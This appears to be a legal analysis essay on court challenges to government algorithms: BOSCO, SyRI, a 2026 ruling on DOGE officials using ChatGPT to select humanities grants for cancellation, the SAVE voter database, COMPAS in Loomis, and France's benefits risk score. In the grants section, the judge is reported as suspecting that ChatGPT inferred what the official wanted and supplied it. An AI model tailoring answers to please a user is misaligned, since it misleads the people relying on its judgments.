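A very small model might give people a risk score based on missed payments and recent changes of address. The code multiplies each count by a weight, adds the results and flags anyone who scores more than 1. If the weights are 0.6 for a missed payment and 0.1 for a move, a person with one missed payment and three moves scores 0.9 and is not flagged. With weights of 0.2 and 0.3, the same person scores 1.1 and is flagged. The code is identical in both versions, so reading it would not reveal that the second gives more weight to a move than to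 a missed payment.

Publishing a model's weights would solve the problem if it had only two. Large models have billions, and few of them have a meaning that a person could compare with a statute. Juan Pedro Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the BOSCO ruling, has since written about systems that learn from data. In *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública*, he considers good data essential to these systems and thinks that effective supervision requires a record of how developers built the system and who was responsible at each stage.

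For a trained model, a claimant needs to know which past cases the developers used, what outcome they trained the model to predict and how often it is wrong for different groups. A model trained on earlier fraud investigations, for instance, may predict whom officials would have suspected instead of who committed fraud. Test results can reveal unequal error rates even if nobody can explain the model's weights. Better still, independent experts could run the model on cases with known answers, changing one fact at a time.

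Training data would be harder to obtain than BOSCO's code, which the Spanish court said contained no personal data. Training data often consists of records about real people, and removing names may not be enough if other details identify someone. In these cases, the procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would help, because a judge or regulator can examine material that the claimant may not see. But the court would need expert help, and the claimant would have to trust a check that she could not repeat.

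The same procedure partly answers the Dutch government's objection in the SyRI case that people will game a system once they know how it works. This objection was weak for BOSCO because the law already states publicly who qualifies for the discount. The code might still reveal which claims the program fails to check, but the ministry could close such gaps. The Spanish government cited the need to protect inspections and confidential decision-making, but gave no reasons specific to BOSCO, and the Tribunal Supremo dismissed these grounds as unfounded.

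The objection is stronger for the exact threshold of a fraud risk score like SyRI's. An authority could reasonably withhold that number from the public while disclosing the types of data it uses and the error rates, and letting a court see the rest. The Spanish judges did not have to decide whether such partial disclosure would be enough.

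## ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

On 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the US government had acted unlawfully when it cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that the officials who chose which grants to cancel had no legal power to do so. The plaintiffs relied on spreadsheets, emails and testimony to prove how officials had used ChatGPT, and did not need its code or weights.

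The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. The Authors Guild, three scholarly associations and seven individual grant recipients sued it. One recipient, William Goldstein, was writing a biography of the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer and had received $50,000 of his $60,000 grant. Another, Elizabeth Kadetsky, said the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her university job to work on her book.

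### How the NEH normally decides

Panels of outside experts first review each proposal, and the agency's staff then make a recommendation. The National Council on the Humanities then advises the NEH's chair, who makes the final decision. The council consists of the chair and 26 private citizens whom the President appoints for their knowledge of the humanities or commitment to them. The chair may not decide without the council's recommendation unless the grant is small or the council takes too long. Adam Wolfson, the acting chair, testified that chairs had followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time.

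The NEH rarely ended a grant early. Wolfson, who had been at the agency for roughly two decades, could remember only a couple of cases, and in the examples he recalled, the recipients had broken the terms of their grants. He knew of no grant that the NEH had cancelled because a new administration disagreed with the topic.

### Two officials and a spreadsheet

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since Joe Biden took office in 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

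Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, soon took over the review. Trump had created DOGE by executive order, as part of his executive office, to cut spending. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before. By the time they first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and had sorted the grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

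Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "not applicable":

1. He took the short description of each project from the staff's spreadsheet. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications or the projects' websites.
2. He gave the description to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and followed by a brief explanation.
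3. He copied the explanations into a spreadsheet as the "DEI Rationale" for each grant.
4. He combined these results with the staff's ratings to produce the lists of grants to cancel.

Fox did not define DEI in the prompt and was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Some of the projects that ChatGPT connected with DEI did concern subjects that people often associate with the term, such as Black history. Others are hard to fit under any definition:

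| Project | Part of ChatGPT's explanation for answering "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | "preserving and celebrating the historic architecture and culture" |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Digitising old broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts | "sharing valuable cultural heritage" |
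| Studying how the plastics industry changed city building codes | "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics" |

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests what Fox wanted and had supplied it. That is possible, but the opinion mentions no test of this, and ChatGPT answered "No" for some projects. The wording of the question may alone explain the other answers, because almost any cultural project relates to diversity or inclusion if the faintest connection counts.

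McMahon counted 1,057 grants that the officials had marked as DEI and cancelled for that reason, about 72% of the roughly 1,477 on DOGE's cancellation lists. That figure probably overstates ChatGPT's role, since the lists also drew on the staff's ratings. The opinion does not give the share of descriptions for which ChatGPT answered "Yes".

### The termination letters

Michael McDonald, then the acting chair, tried to save some of the grants. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the stated rationale showed no DEI component. But he added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McDonald did not know that the rationales came from ChatGPT, and later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for this task.

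DOGE wrote the termination letters, added McDonald's typed signature with his permission, and sent them from an address outside the NEH's email system. In one version, DOGE told recipients that the NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda" and accused them of failing to comply with the terms of their grants, without checking whether they had complied. The letter did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

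Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. Most were for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

### How the prompt became evidence

Recipients could not have learned of the prompt from these letters, and the government did not volunteer it. When a US court reviews an agency's decision, the agency must hand over the administrative record, which is all the material the decision-makers considered. The government produced 27 documents, none of which showed how anyone had chosen which grants to cancel. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete and allowed discovery. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, and the claimants' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath.

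The documents and the testimony were much stronger evidence together than alone. For example, ChatGPT had linked a documentary about the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black people after the American Civil War, to DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. The spreadsheet proved that ChatGPT gave this explanation, but not that anyone agreed with it. When a lawyer asked Fox, he said he agreed, because the film was "focused on a singular race".

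On 6 March 2026, the claimants used this evidence to ask for judgment without a trial, according to the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026). They also put videos of the testimony online. Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al* reports that on 23 March the court allowed them to repost the videos, because the witnesses were public officials acting in that role.

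Other evidence was lost because the officials had also used the messaging app Signal, which had automatically deleted messages. The associations asked the court to penalise the government for this. McMahon criticised the officials but refused, because the claimants had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to keep evidence from them. The claimants were fortunate that Fox worked in spreadsheets, because if he had typed the descriptions into a chat window and saved only a final list, they might have had little evidence of how he chose the grants.

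### No power over the grants

McMahon held that the cancellations were beyond the legal authority of those who made them. In Robodebt, the responsible department had raised debts without a proper legal basis, but here Congress had given the power over grants to someone other than the people who cancelled them.

When no statute gives the claimant a right to sue, US courts accept this argument only if the claimant shows that Congress has not ruled out judicial review, that there is no other adequate way to bring the complaint, and that the officials plainly exceeded their powers. No act of Congress gave DOGE any authority over NEH grants. The President had ordered it to advise agency heads, and in a dispute over DOGE's records, the government had described its role to the Supreme Court as "purely advisory".

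The government replied that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he had. McMahon gave more weight to his email of 1 April. She also noted that he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others.

ChatGPT mattered little to this holding. Fox's use of it helped show that DOGE had devised the selection method, but DOGE would have had no more authority if he had read every application himself. Discovery made the difference. In July 2025, before discovery began, McMahon had found that the claimants were not yet likely to win on this point.

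### Viewpoint discrimination

Under the First Amendment, the government may promote its own message but may not penalise private speakers for theirs. McMahon found that the grants funded private speech by their recipients, who may copyright their work and must state that it does not necessarily represent the NEH's views.

The government argued that it did not have to subsidise every kind of speech, citing cases such as *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules that kept federal family planning money away from abortion. McMahon answered that Congress itself had set that limit. It had set no limit on DEI for the NEH, and had told the agency to support work that reflects the country's diversity and to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented. DOGE had also cancelled grants that people already held, instead of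 setting priorities for new ones.

Fox used ChatGPT to apply the unlawful criterion, but whether the answers were right did not matter. The Dutch house in Albany involved no opinion about DEI. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that the government can violate the First Amendment by punishing someone for a view it wrongly thinks they hold. That case concerned a police officer whose superiors mistakenly believed he supported a candidate for mayor.

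McMahon found that targeting grants because the Biden administration had awarded them was a further violation. Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a list of 1,295 awards titled "Biden Grants", and McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate". This finding also protects the roughly 400 recipients whose grants the officials had not marked as DEI, so their success did not depend on ChatGPT.

### Equal protection

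When the US government classifies people by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion, it must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The tests for sex and sexual orientation are somewhat less strict. McMahon found that DOGE had used all these characteristics to choose which grants to cancel, both in Fox's keyword searches and in ChatGPT's explanations. The government said it wanted to reward merit and reduce waste, but she replied that a project's connection with a race or religion is not a measure of merit or waste.

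The most important evidence was ChatGPT's explanations, which showed that in hundreds of cases it had answered "Yes" only because the project involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. It linked a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans to DEI, but not a reading programme for veterans and other residents of West Texas. When asked, Fox said he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race in what it counted as DEI. The claimants added their equal protection claims only after discovery had produced this evidence.

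This holding may be the hardest to defend on appeal. The labels described the subjects of the projects, not the race or sex of the recipients, so a white historian could lose a grant for studying Black history. Equal protection is guaranteed to people, and McMahon says little about why classifying grants by topic amounts to classifying people by race or sex.

One answer is that DOGE treated topics as less worthy because of the groups they concerned. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* notes in support that DOGE ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual".

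### Blaming ChatGPT

The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. It said Fox had used the tool only to bring out the context in the grant descriptions. McMahon compared blaming ChatGPT to the excuse of a character played by the comedian Flip Wilson, who claimed the devil made her do it. She added that lawyers who file court papers with citations invented by AI cannot blame the software either.

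Her legal answer was that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results. When the government adopts AI classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

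More checking would not necessarily have changed the ruling. Even if Fox had reviewed every answer and corrected half of them, the rest would still have been official decisions based on a forbidden criterion.

### The claim that the court did not decide

The Authors Guild also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to give reasoned explanations for their decisions. This claim would have tested DOGE's method most directly, because the court would have had to consider whether officials may cancel a grant based on a short description, an undefined term and an explanation that nobody checked.

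McMahon left the question open. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had indicated that some challenges under this Act to grant cancellations belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. The Guild acknowledged that these orders appeared to rule out its claim for now, and winning it would have brought no additional relief. The opinion gives many examples of ChatGPT's poor reasoning, but it does not hold that relying on such reasoning is unlawful in itself.

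### Did the court ban decisions by AI?

McMahon is scathing about how DOGE used ChatGPT, but her orders do not mention AI. They forbid the government to enforce these cancellations or repeat them on similar grounds, and she wrote that the NEH may still act on "lawful and individualized grounds". Given her criticism, it is understandable that some coverage put AI at the centre of the ruling, including Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). The law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) also stressed the "AI-assisted" review.

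An earlier order by McMahon is the best evidence that the First Amendment ruling did not depend on AI. In July 2025 she temporarily blocked the cancellations that the Authors Guild had challenged, because they probably violated the First Amendment (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). She had no evidence about ChatGPT at the time.

If Fox and Cavanaugh had sorted the grants by hand, DOGE would still have had no power over them, and the two men would still have cancelled projects for the views they seemed to express. The equal protection claim might have been harder to prove without the written reason ChatGPT gave with each answer, since people sorting by hand need not record one.

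The officials could have defined DEI in the prompt, included the full application and told ChatGPT to ignore passing mentions. The house in Albany and the Boston Pops broadcasts would then probably have kept their funding. But the grants left on the list would have been those that most clearly expressed the disfavoured view, so the officials would have discriminated against that view more accurately. An instruction to ignore race, sex and religion might have weakened the equal protection claim, though ChatGPT probably could not have followed it while looking for DEI.

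AI arguably still affected the outcome for many recipients. ChatGPT helped two people with no background in the humanities produce reasons for mass cancellations in about three weeks. Reading the applications would have taken far longer, and some projects might have survived. McMahon also faulted DOGE for making no effort to prevent racial discrimination. A later court could build on that remark to require checks for bias, like those the British judges required in *Bridges*, but she did not announce such a duty herself.

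The officials' criteria for choosing which grants to cancel mattered more than their use of ChatGPT. If the NEH's chair had used a language model to find recipients who had missed their financial reports, and staff had confirmed each case before ending a grant, none of the three holdings would obviously apply. A recipient could still argue that the NEH had made a mistake or acted unreasonably.

### The injunction and the appeals

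McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and notify everyone affected. She also barred it from giving the money to others on the basis of the cancellations. The order benefits recipients who never sued, because she allowed the Authors Guild case to proceed as a class action. But it does not require the government to pay anyone immediately. An order to pay might have turned the case into a contract claim that belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, so recipients whom the NEH still refuses to pay may need to file a separate lawsuit there.

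The NEH has meanwhile changed what it funds. Veltman (2026), in *NEH announces $41M in new grants*, reported in July that the latest awards reflected the administration's interest in topics such as the country's founding. The ruling allows for this, since McMahon accepted that a new administration may set its own priorities for future grants within the limits of the NEH statute and the Constitution.

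Two disputes have reached the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that the associations originally also challenged the elimination of NEH programmes and mass dismissals of staff. McMahon dismissed those claims in 2025. According to ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026), the associations appealed over the closed offices and programmes, with a hearing set for 29 May 2026. The other dispute, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, is over whether the grant cancellations violated equal protection. The court does not appear to have ruled on this yet.

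Jurisdiction is probably the greatest threat to the whole ruling. In a Supreme Court emergency order on medical research grants, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, thought that the lower court probably could not hear the challenge to the cancellations themselves. McMahon replied that the claims in that case rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, not on the Constitution. She added that the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear First Amendment claims or order the relief she granted, so the government's argument would leave recipients with no court to turn to. Her reply is strong, but the government continues to make the jurisdiction argument elsewhere. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers also focused on jurisdiction in the Harvard appeal.

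The First Amendment holding is not entirely safe either. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that judges of another federal appeal court, the Seventh Circuit, seemed doubtful at a hearing that cuts to an Illinois nonprofit's education grants amounted to viewpoint discrimination. But judges' questions at a hearing are a poor guide to their ruling, and few claimants have a spreadsheet of the government's reasons for each grant.

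## Challenges lost, suspended or undecided

A government that loses in court may keep its system running if a higher court suspends the ruling. This happened in 2026 with SAVE, a federal database that American states use to check whether voters are citizens. A judge set aside its expanded version on 22 June, and the Supreme Court suspended her ruling on 25 September. Wisconsin's highest court rejected a challenge to the use of a secret risk score at sentencing in 2016, and France's highest administrative court does not appear to have ruled yet on a challenge to a score that picks households for benefit checks.

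### What changed in SAVE

Congress created SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) in 1986 so that public bodies could check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for benefits. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs it. For decades, officials usually had to enter a number that DHS had issued to the person to search immigration records in SAVE. Most people born in the United States have no such number, so officials generally could not look them up.

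In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give state and local officials a way to verify the citizenship of voters. He also told the Social Security Administration (SSA) to open its records for this purpose. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the new version a week later. It differed from the old one in three ways, according to the judge who later reviewed it, Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*:

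- SAVE could search the SSA's master file, which contains Social Security numbers, dates and places of birth, and citizenship codes.
- It covered people who have been citizens since birth.
- Officials could upload a list and check many people at once.

A search of the voter roll works as follows:

1. An election official uploads a spreadsheet with voters' names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers.
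2. SAVE sends the list to the SSA, which compares it with the master file.
3. The SSA tells DHS which details match, whether its records show the person as a citizen, and whether the person has died. If the official entered only part of a Social Security number, the SSA gives DHS the full one.
4. If the person may not be a citizen and a DHS number is available, SAVE also searches immigration records, and staff may review the result.
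5. The official receives an answer such as "U.S. Citizen" or a request for more information.

Under the standard agreement with DHS, the official must ask the voter for proof of citizenship whenever SAVE gives any answer other than "citizen".

In its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026), the government told an appeals court that SAVE was important, particularly to the states as the November election approached. Texas ran its whole roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE in 2025 and announced that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens".

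### Citizens flagged by mistake

SSA citizenship codes can be years out of date. An immigrant who receives a Social Security number and later becomes a citizen does not have to tell the SSA until she asks for a replacement card or claims a benefit. The SSA had warned that the data was accurate for its own programmes but might not be current for other uses. DHS noted in internal documents in 2025 that the gaps could cause "incomplete or false results".

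The search of immigration records in step 4 can correct an old code, but only if SAVE has the person's DHS number. If SAVE doesn't have the number, it prompts the election official for it. Local officials rarely have it, so they write to the voter.

Four naturalised members of the League of Women Voters, a group that promotes voting, received such letters in Texas and had 30 days to prove their citizenship. Two did so and stayed on the roll. Texas cancelled the registrations of the other two, one of whom did not know about it at the time. Texas argued that it never removes a voter solely because of SAVE's result. This is true, but the safeguard is a letter with a deadline, which can easily fail, as it did when Centrelink sent eight letters to Deanna Amato's old address.

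In Travis County, Texas, an investigation found that 25% of the people flagged as noncitizens had already proved their citizenship. Texas did not dispute this. The figure comes from one county, so it is not an error rate for the whole system. It also leaves out any citizens who had not yet shown proof, so the share of wrong flags there may have been higher.

The government and Texas stressed that the problem affects only a small part of the electorate, but a large share of the flags could still be wrong. Suppose a county has a million registered voters, including 100 noncitizens and 40,000 naturalised citizens. If 1% of the naturalised citizens have outdated records that SAVE cannot correct, SAVE flags 400 citizens along with the 100 noncitizens. It is then wrong about only 0.04% of the voters it checked, but 80% of the people it flagged are citizens.

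### The ruling of 22 June

The League and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and campaign group, sued in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the federal district court in Washington refused an emergency order that November because the groups had not yet shown irreparable harm. By June 2026, states had run their voter rolls through SAVE and the League could cite the four Texans. Sooknanan ruled for the claimants on three grounds.

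The first was the Social Security Act, which forbids officials to disclose Social Security numbers and related records. In its written arguments, the government said only that the claimants could not sue over this rule and that other laws authorised the disclosure. It did not claim that the new SAVE complied with the rule, so Sooknanan treated the breach as conceded.

The second was the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after a public outcry over plans for a national data centre. The Act requires an agency to get a person's written consent before giving their record to another agency, unless an exception applies. The government relied on the exception for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The SSA had collected its data to administer benefits and establish who may work, and Sooknanan saw no connection between those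 purposes and checking voters. Her reasoning resembles purpose limitation in the Dutch and German cases, but it rests on a statute that Congress can override.

The Privacy Act also requires an agency to publish a notice and invite comments at least 30 days before it puts records to a new use. DHS published its notice on 31 October 2025, five months after the launch. It accepted public comments until 1 December, the same day it said the new uses would take effect. DHS staff had recorded that the new system was "not in compliance" with the Act.

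Sooknanan's third ground was that the agencies had not given a reasoned explanation for the change, as the Administrative Procedure Act requires. Without public comments, they had not considered people who gave the SSA information for one purpose, or left an old record uncorrected, without knowing that it could affect their right to vote.

None of these holdings required proof that SAVE was inaccurate. The wrong flags mattered because they showed that the League's members had been harmed and could therefore sue. Sooknanan thought the agencies had also broken the Privacy Act's accuracy rules, but she did not base her decision on this, and she did not decide the constitutional claims.

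The government's main defence was that section 1373 of the federal immigration code, enacted in 1996, overrode the privacy statutes. Under that section, no official may prohibit or restrict anyone from sending information about a person's citizenship or immigration status to the immigration authorities, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The section also requires DHS to answer states and local authorities that ask about someone's status for a lawful purpose.

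Sooknanan disagreed. Courts do not lightly assume that a new law implicitly repeals an older one, and she read section 1373 as banning the obstruction of disclosure, not as authorizing disclosure. Justice Department lawyers had taken a similar view in 1999, when they considered whether section 1373 overrode the confidentiality of the census. She also pointed to another part of the same 1996 law, which lets the SSA confirm workers' details for employers under strict limits. Those limits would make little sense if section 1373 had already opened the SSA's files.

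The judge set aside the expanded SAVE system and the two notices that described it. The older version could continue, so states could still check individuals by their DHS numbers.

### Conflicting orders and two refusals

During the lawsuit, the government signed consent decrees, which are settlements that a court approves and can enforce, in other federal courts, and it argued that a ruling against SAVE might conflict with them. Sooknanan replied that the League had no say in those agreements and questioned whether the government had acted fairly in making them while her case was under way. A contrary ruling in Florida added to the conflict, which Smith (2026) highlighted in *D.C. Circuit Keeps SAVE Block Amid Clashing Court Orders*, an article on a conservative legal blog. Only a higher court could resolve the conflict, because one federal district judge cannot overrule another.

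The government first asked Sooknanan for a stay. She refused, objecting that it was disputing points it had previously conceded (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). The government now argued that SAVE complied with the Social Security Act's confidentiality rule. Sooknanan invited it to file a separate motion so that she could consider this argument properly, but it went straight to the appeals court.

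On 4 September the D.C. Circuit also refused a stay, by two votes to one, in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Judges Srinivasan and Wilkins concentrated on the late argument. They saw no reason to grant extraordinary relief on the basis of a point that no court had yet fully examined, and said the government had not made a strong case on it anyway. They also ordered a faster timetable for the appeal itself.

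The third judge, Gregory Katsas, would have granted the stay. According to Smith, he argued that SAVE gave states information about people they had already identified and did not hand over Social Security numbers. This reasonably describes what an election official receives after entering a full number. It fits the earlier transfer from the SSA to DHS less well, because the SSA supplies full numbers when the official has entered only part of one. Both sides accepted that the confidentiality rule also covers transfers between federal agencies.

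### The Supreme Court's stay

Four days later the government applied to the Supreme Court. In the Department of Homeland Security's *DHS v League of Women Voters Stay Application* (2026), it argued that the claimants had no standing, meaning they had not suffered the kind of harm that entitles someone to sue. It had told the appeals court that any harm to voters came from independent decisions by state officials.

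In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court majority found in an unsigned opinion that the challengers had standing, but still granted the stay. It considered a League member in Louisiana, a naturalised citizen whom the SSA still lists as a noncitizen. Because Louisiana used the new SAVE, she would probably have had to prove her citizenship again. The majority held that having to take such steps to avoid harm was enough for standing. This part of the opinion may help people challenge other flagging systems before an authority has taken anything away from them.

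On the merits, however, the majority thought the government would probably win. The justices reasoned that because section 1373 forbids officials to obstruct the flow of citizenship information to DHS, it necessarily authorises DHS to request and receive that information. Otherwise an SSA official would break section 1373 by withholding a record and the privacy laws by releasing it, and the majority thought it unlikely that Congress had intended this. It also thought that DHS's duty to answer questions from the states implied a system much like the new SAVE. If section 1373 overrides the privacy laws, all three of Sooknanan's grounds probably fail.

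The majority then found that the government would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, because it could not use the system it considered best for answering the states. *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database* (Stella, 2026) reports that the opinion also referred to federal help with "the proper administration of the midterm elections".

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. She read section 1373 as a limit on what officials and agencies may do. On her reading, if Congress has made a record confidential, a statute restricts the disclosure, not an official. The majority called this distinction "illusory", reasoning that a law restricts disclosure only when somebody invokes it to refuse a request.

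Jackson's reading is closer to the wording of section 1373, which addresses entities, officials, persons and agencies. The majority can answer that the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision" must have some effect, and that an official who refuses a request will nearly always cite a law. But the majority's argument has no obvious limit. The census also collects information about people under a promise of confidentiality, and in its 1999 opinion the Justice Department thought section 1373 did not clearly override that promise. The appeals court may also have to decide whether full Social Security numbers count as information "regarding" citizenship.

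Jackson also objected to how the majority had weighed the harms. She thought that burdening or disenfranchising even a few lawful voters outweighed the harm to a government that probably lacked the authority it claimed. Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Use Beefed-Up Citizenship Verification System* (2026) reports that she took some consolation from a federal law that bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election. States could therefore make only individual checks before the November vote, but that protection ended with the election.

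The majority wrote only about what was likely and did not reverse Sooknanan's judgment. The stay lasts until the appeals court has ruled and the Supreme Court has dealt with any request to hear the case, according to the Supreme Court's docket. So even if the League wins the appeal, the government can keep using the new SAVE while it seeks Supreme Court review. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

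### A secret risk score at sentencing

*State v. Loomis* concerned COMPAS, a risk assessment tool whose formula was kept secret by the company that made it. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also connected him with a drive-by shooting, which he denied. A report for the sentencing judge included his COMPAS results, which rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge cited this rating among his reasons for sentencing Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

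Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process in three ways. He could not check its accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. The score described how people like him tended to behave, although he was entitled to an individual sentence. And the formula took his sex into account.

In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It pointed out that COMPAS used public records and Loomis's own answers to a questionnaire, so he could check their accuracy. The score was only one of several considerations, and the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. On the use of sex in the formula, the court accepted that men and women reoffend at different rates, so ignoring sex would make the formula less accurate. The court also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge gave any weight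 to his sex.

The ruling is weakest on secrecy. A defendant who confirms that he has two earlier arrests still does not know whether they were a minor factor in his rating or the main reason for it. In Idaho, Judge Winmill ordered access to a secret scoring booklet for this reason. The best explanation for the difference is that Idaho's scores fed directly into a person's budget, while the Wisconsin judge could disregard the COMPAS rating. The Wisconsin case therefore depends on whether judges actually disregard such ratings, which is hard to establish from a sentencing transcript.

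The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the score is based on group data and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend;
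- some studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders as higher risks than it should;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population;
- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

These warnings give judges reasons to be careful but no method for adjusting a score. A judge who reads that the tool may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders cannot tell whether it has done so for a particular defendant, or by how much. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin courts.

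### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, pays child, housing and disability benefits and the minimum income. Each month it calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each of the more than 13 million households it pays. The higher the score, the more likely the household is to face a check, in which an inspector may visit the home and examine bank statements. The agency built the score by thoroughly checking several thousand randomly chosen households and looking for characteristics that were more common among those with overpayments.

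Because the agency chose these households at random, the score reflects where errors occur rather than whom inspectors used to suspect. But it counts honest mistakes as well as fraud, and people make more mistakes when their income changes often or their benefit has complicated rules.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained the code of earlier versions and published an analysis in 2023. A low income, unemployment, receiving the minimum income and a high rent relative to income all raised a household's score. Having a job while receiving the allowance for disabled adults also raised it.

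In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and 13 other organisations challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court (case 498440). They argue that scoring so many people is a disproportionate use of personal data and that the score discriminates.

The disabled workers' allowance is the clearest basis for a claim of direct discrimination, because only disabled people receive it. French law also bans discrimination based on family situation, place of residence and vulnerability caused by poverty, so the organisations can make arguments that would fail in many other countries. Indirect discrimination occurs when seemingly neutral criteria leave a protected group worse off. For example, giving single parents higher scores would affect women more than men, because women head most single-parent families.

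The agency says it is looking for incorrect payments, not for poor people. It also points out that the score only selects cases, that an inspector decides whether there is an error, and that some checks find that a household was underpaid. This is a serious defence against the indirect claim, because recovering overpayments is a legitimate aim and the score finds them more efficiently than random checks do. It is a less convincing answer to the direct claim, since a disabled worker who has made no mistake is still more likely to be inspected because she receives a disability benefit.

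The code that La Quadrature du Net analysed was old, so it could not prove how the current score works. This has been less of an obstacle since the current model became public in January 2026. The dispute has also produced an internal study from 2025 and an opinion from the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman. The Hague District Court had no comparable material when it considered SyRI. The Conseil d'État does not appear to have decided the case yet.

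### Why courts seldom decide discrimination claims

Claimants often argue that an algorithm discriminates, but judges can usually avoid ruling on that question. In the SyRI case, the risk of bias was only an additional reason to demand transparency. In *Bridges*, the police lost because they had not checked for bias, though no one had found any. The humanities grants case was an exception because ChatGPT had produced a written reason for each answer.

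Even with full access to the results, the parties may disagree about what counts as unequal treatment. Suppose an agency scores 1,000 single parents and 1,000 couples, and has overpaid 200 of the single parents and 50 of the couples.

| | Single parents | Couples |
|---|---|---|
| Households flagged | 200 | 50 |
| Flagged households with an overpayment | 140 (70%) | 35 (70%) |
| Flagged households without an overpayment | 60 | 15 |
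| Chance that a household without an overpayment gets a flag | 60 of 800 (7.5%) | 15 of 950 (1.6%) |

The agency can rightly say that the score treats both groups alike in one respect, because 70% of the flags are correct in each. But a single parent whose payments are correct also has grounds to object, because she is almost five times as likely to face an inspection as a couple whose payments are also correct. When overpayments are more common in one group, an imperfect score generally cannot equalize both the share of flags that are correct and the risk of inspection for people whose payments are correct.

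The same disagreement arose over COMPAS. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risks, compared with about 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. To rule on whether COMPAS discriminated, a court would first have to decide which comparison the law requires. The Wisconsin judges did not have to, because Loomis had not claimed racial discrimination.

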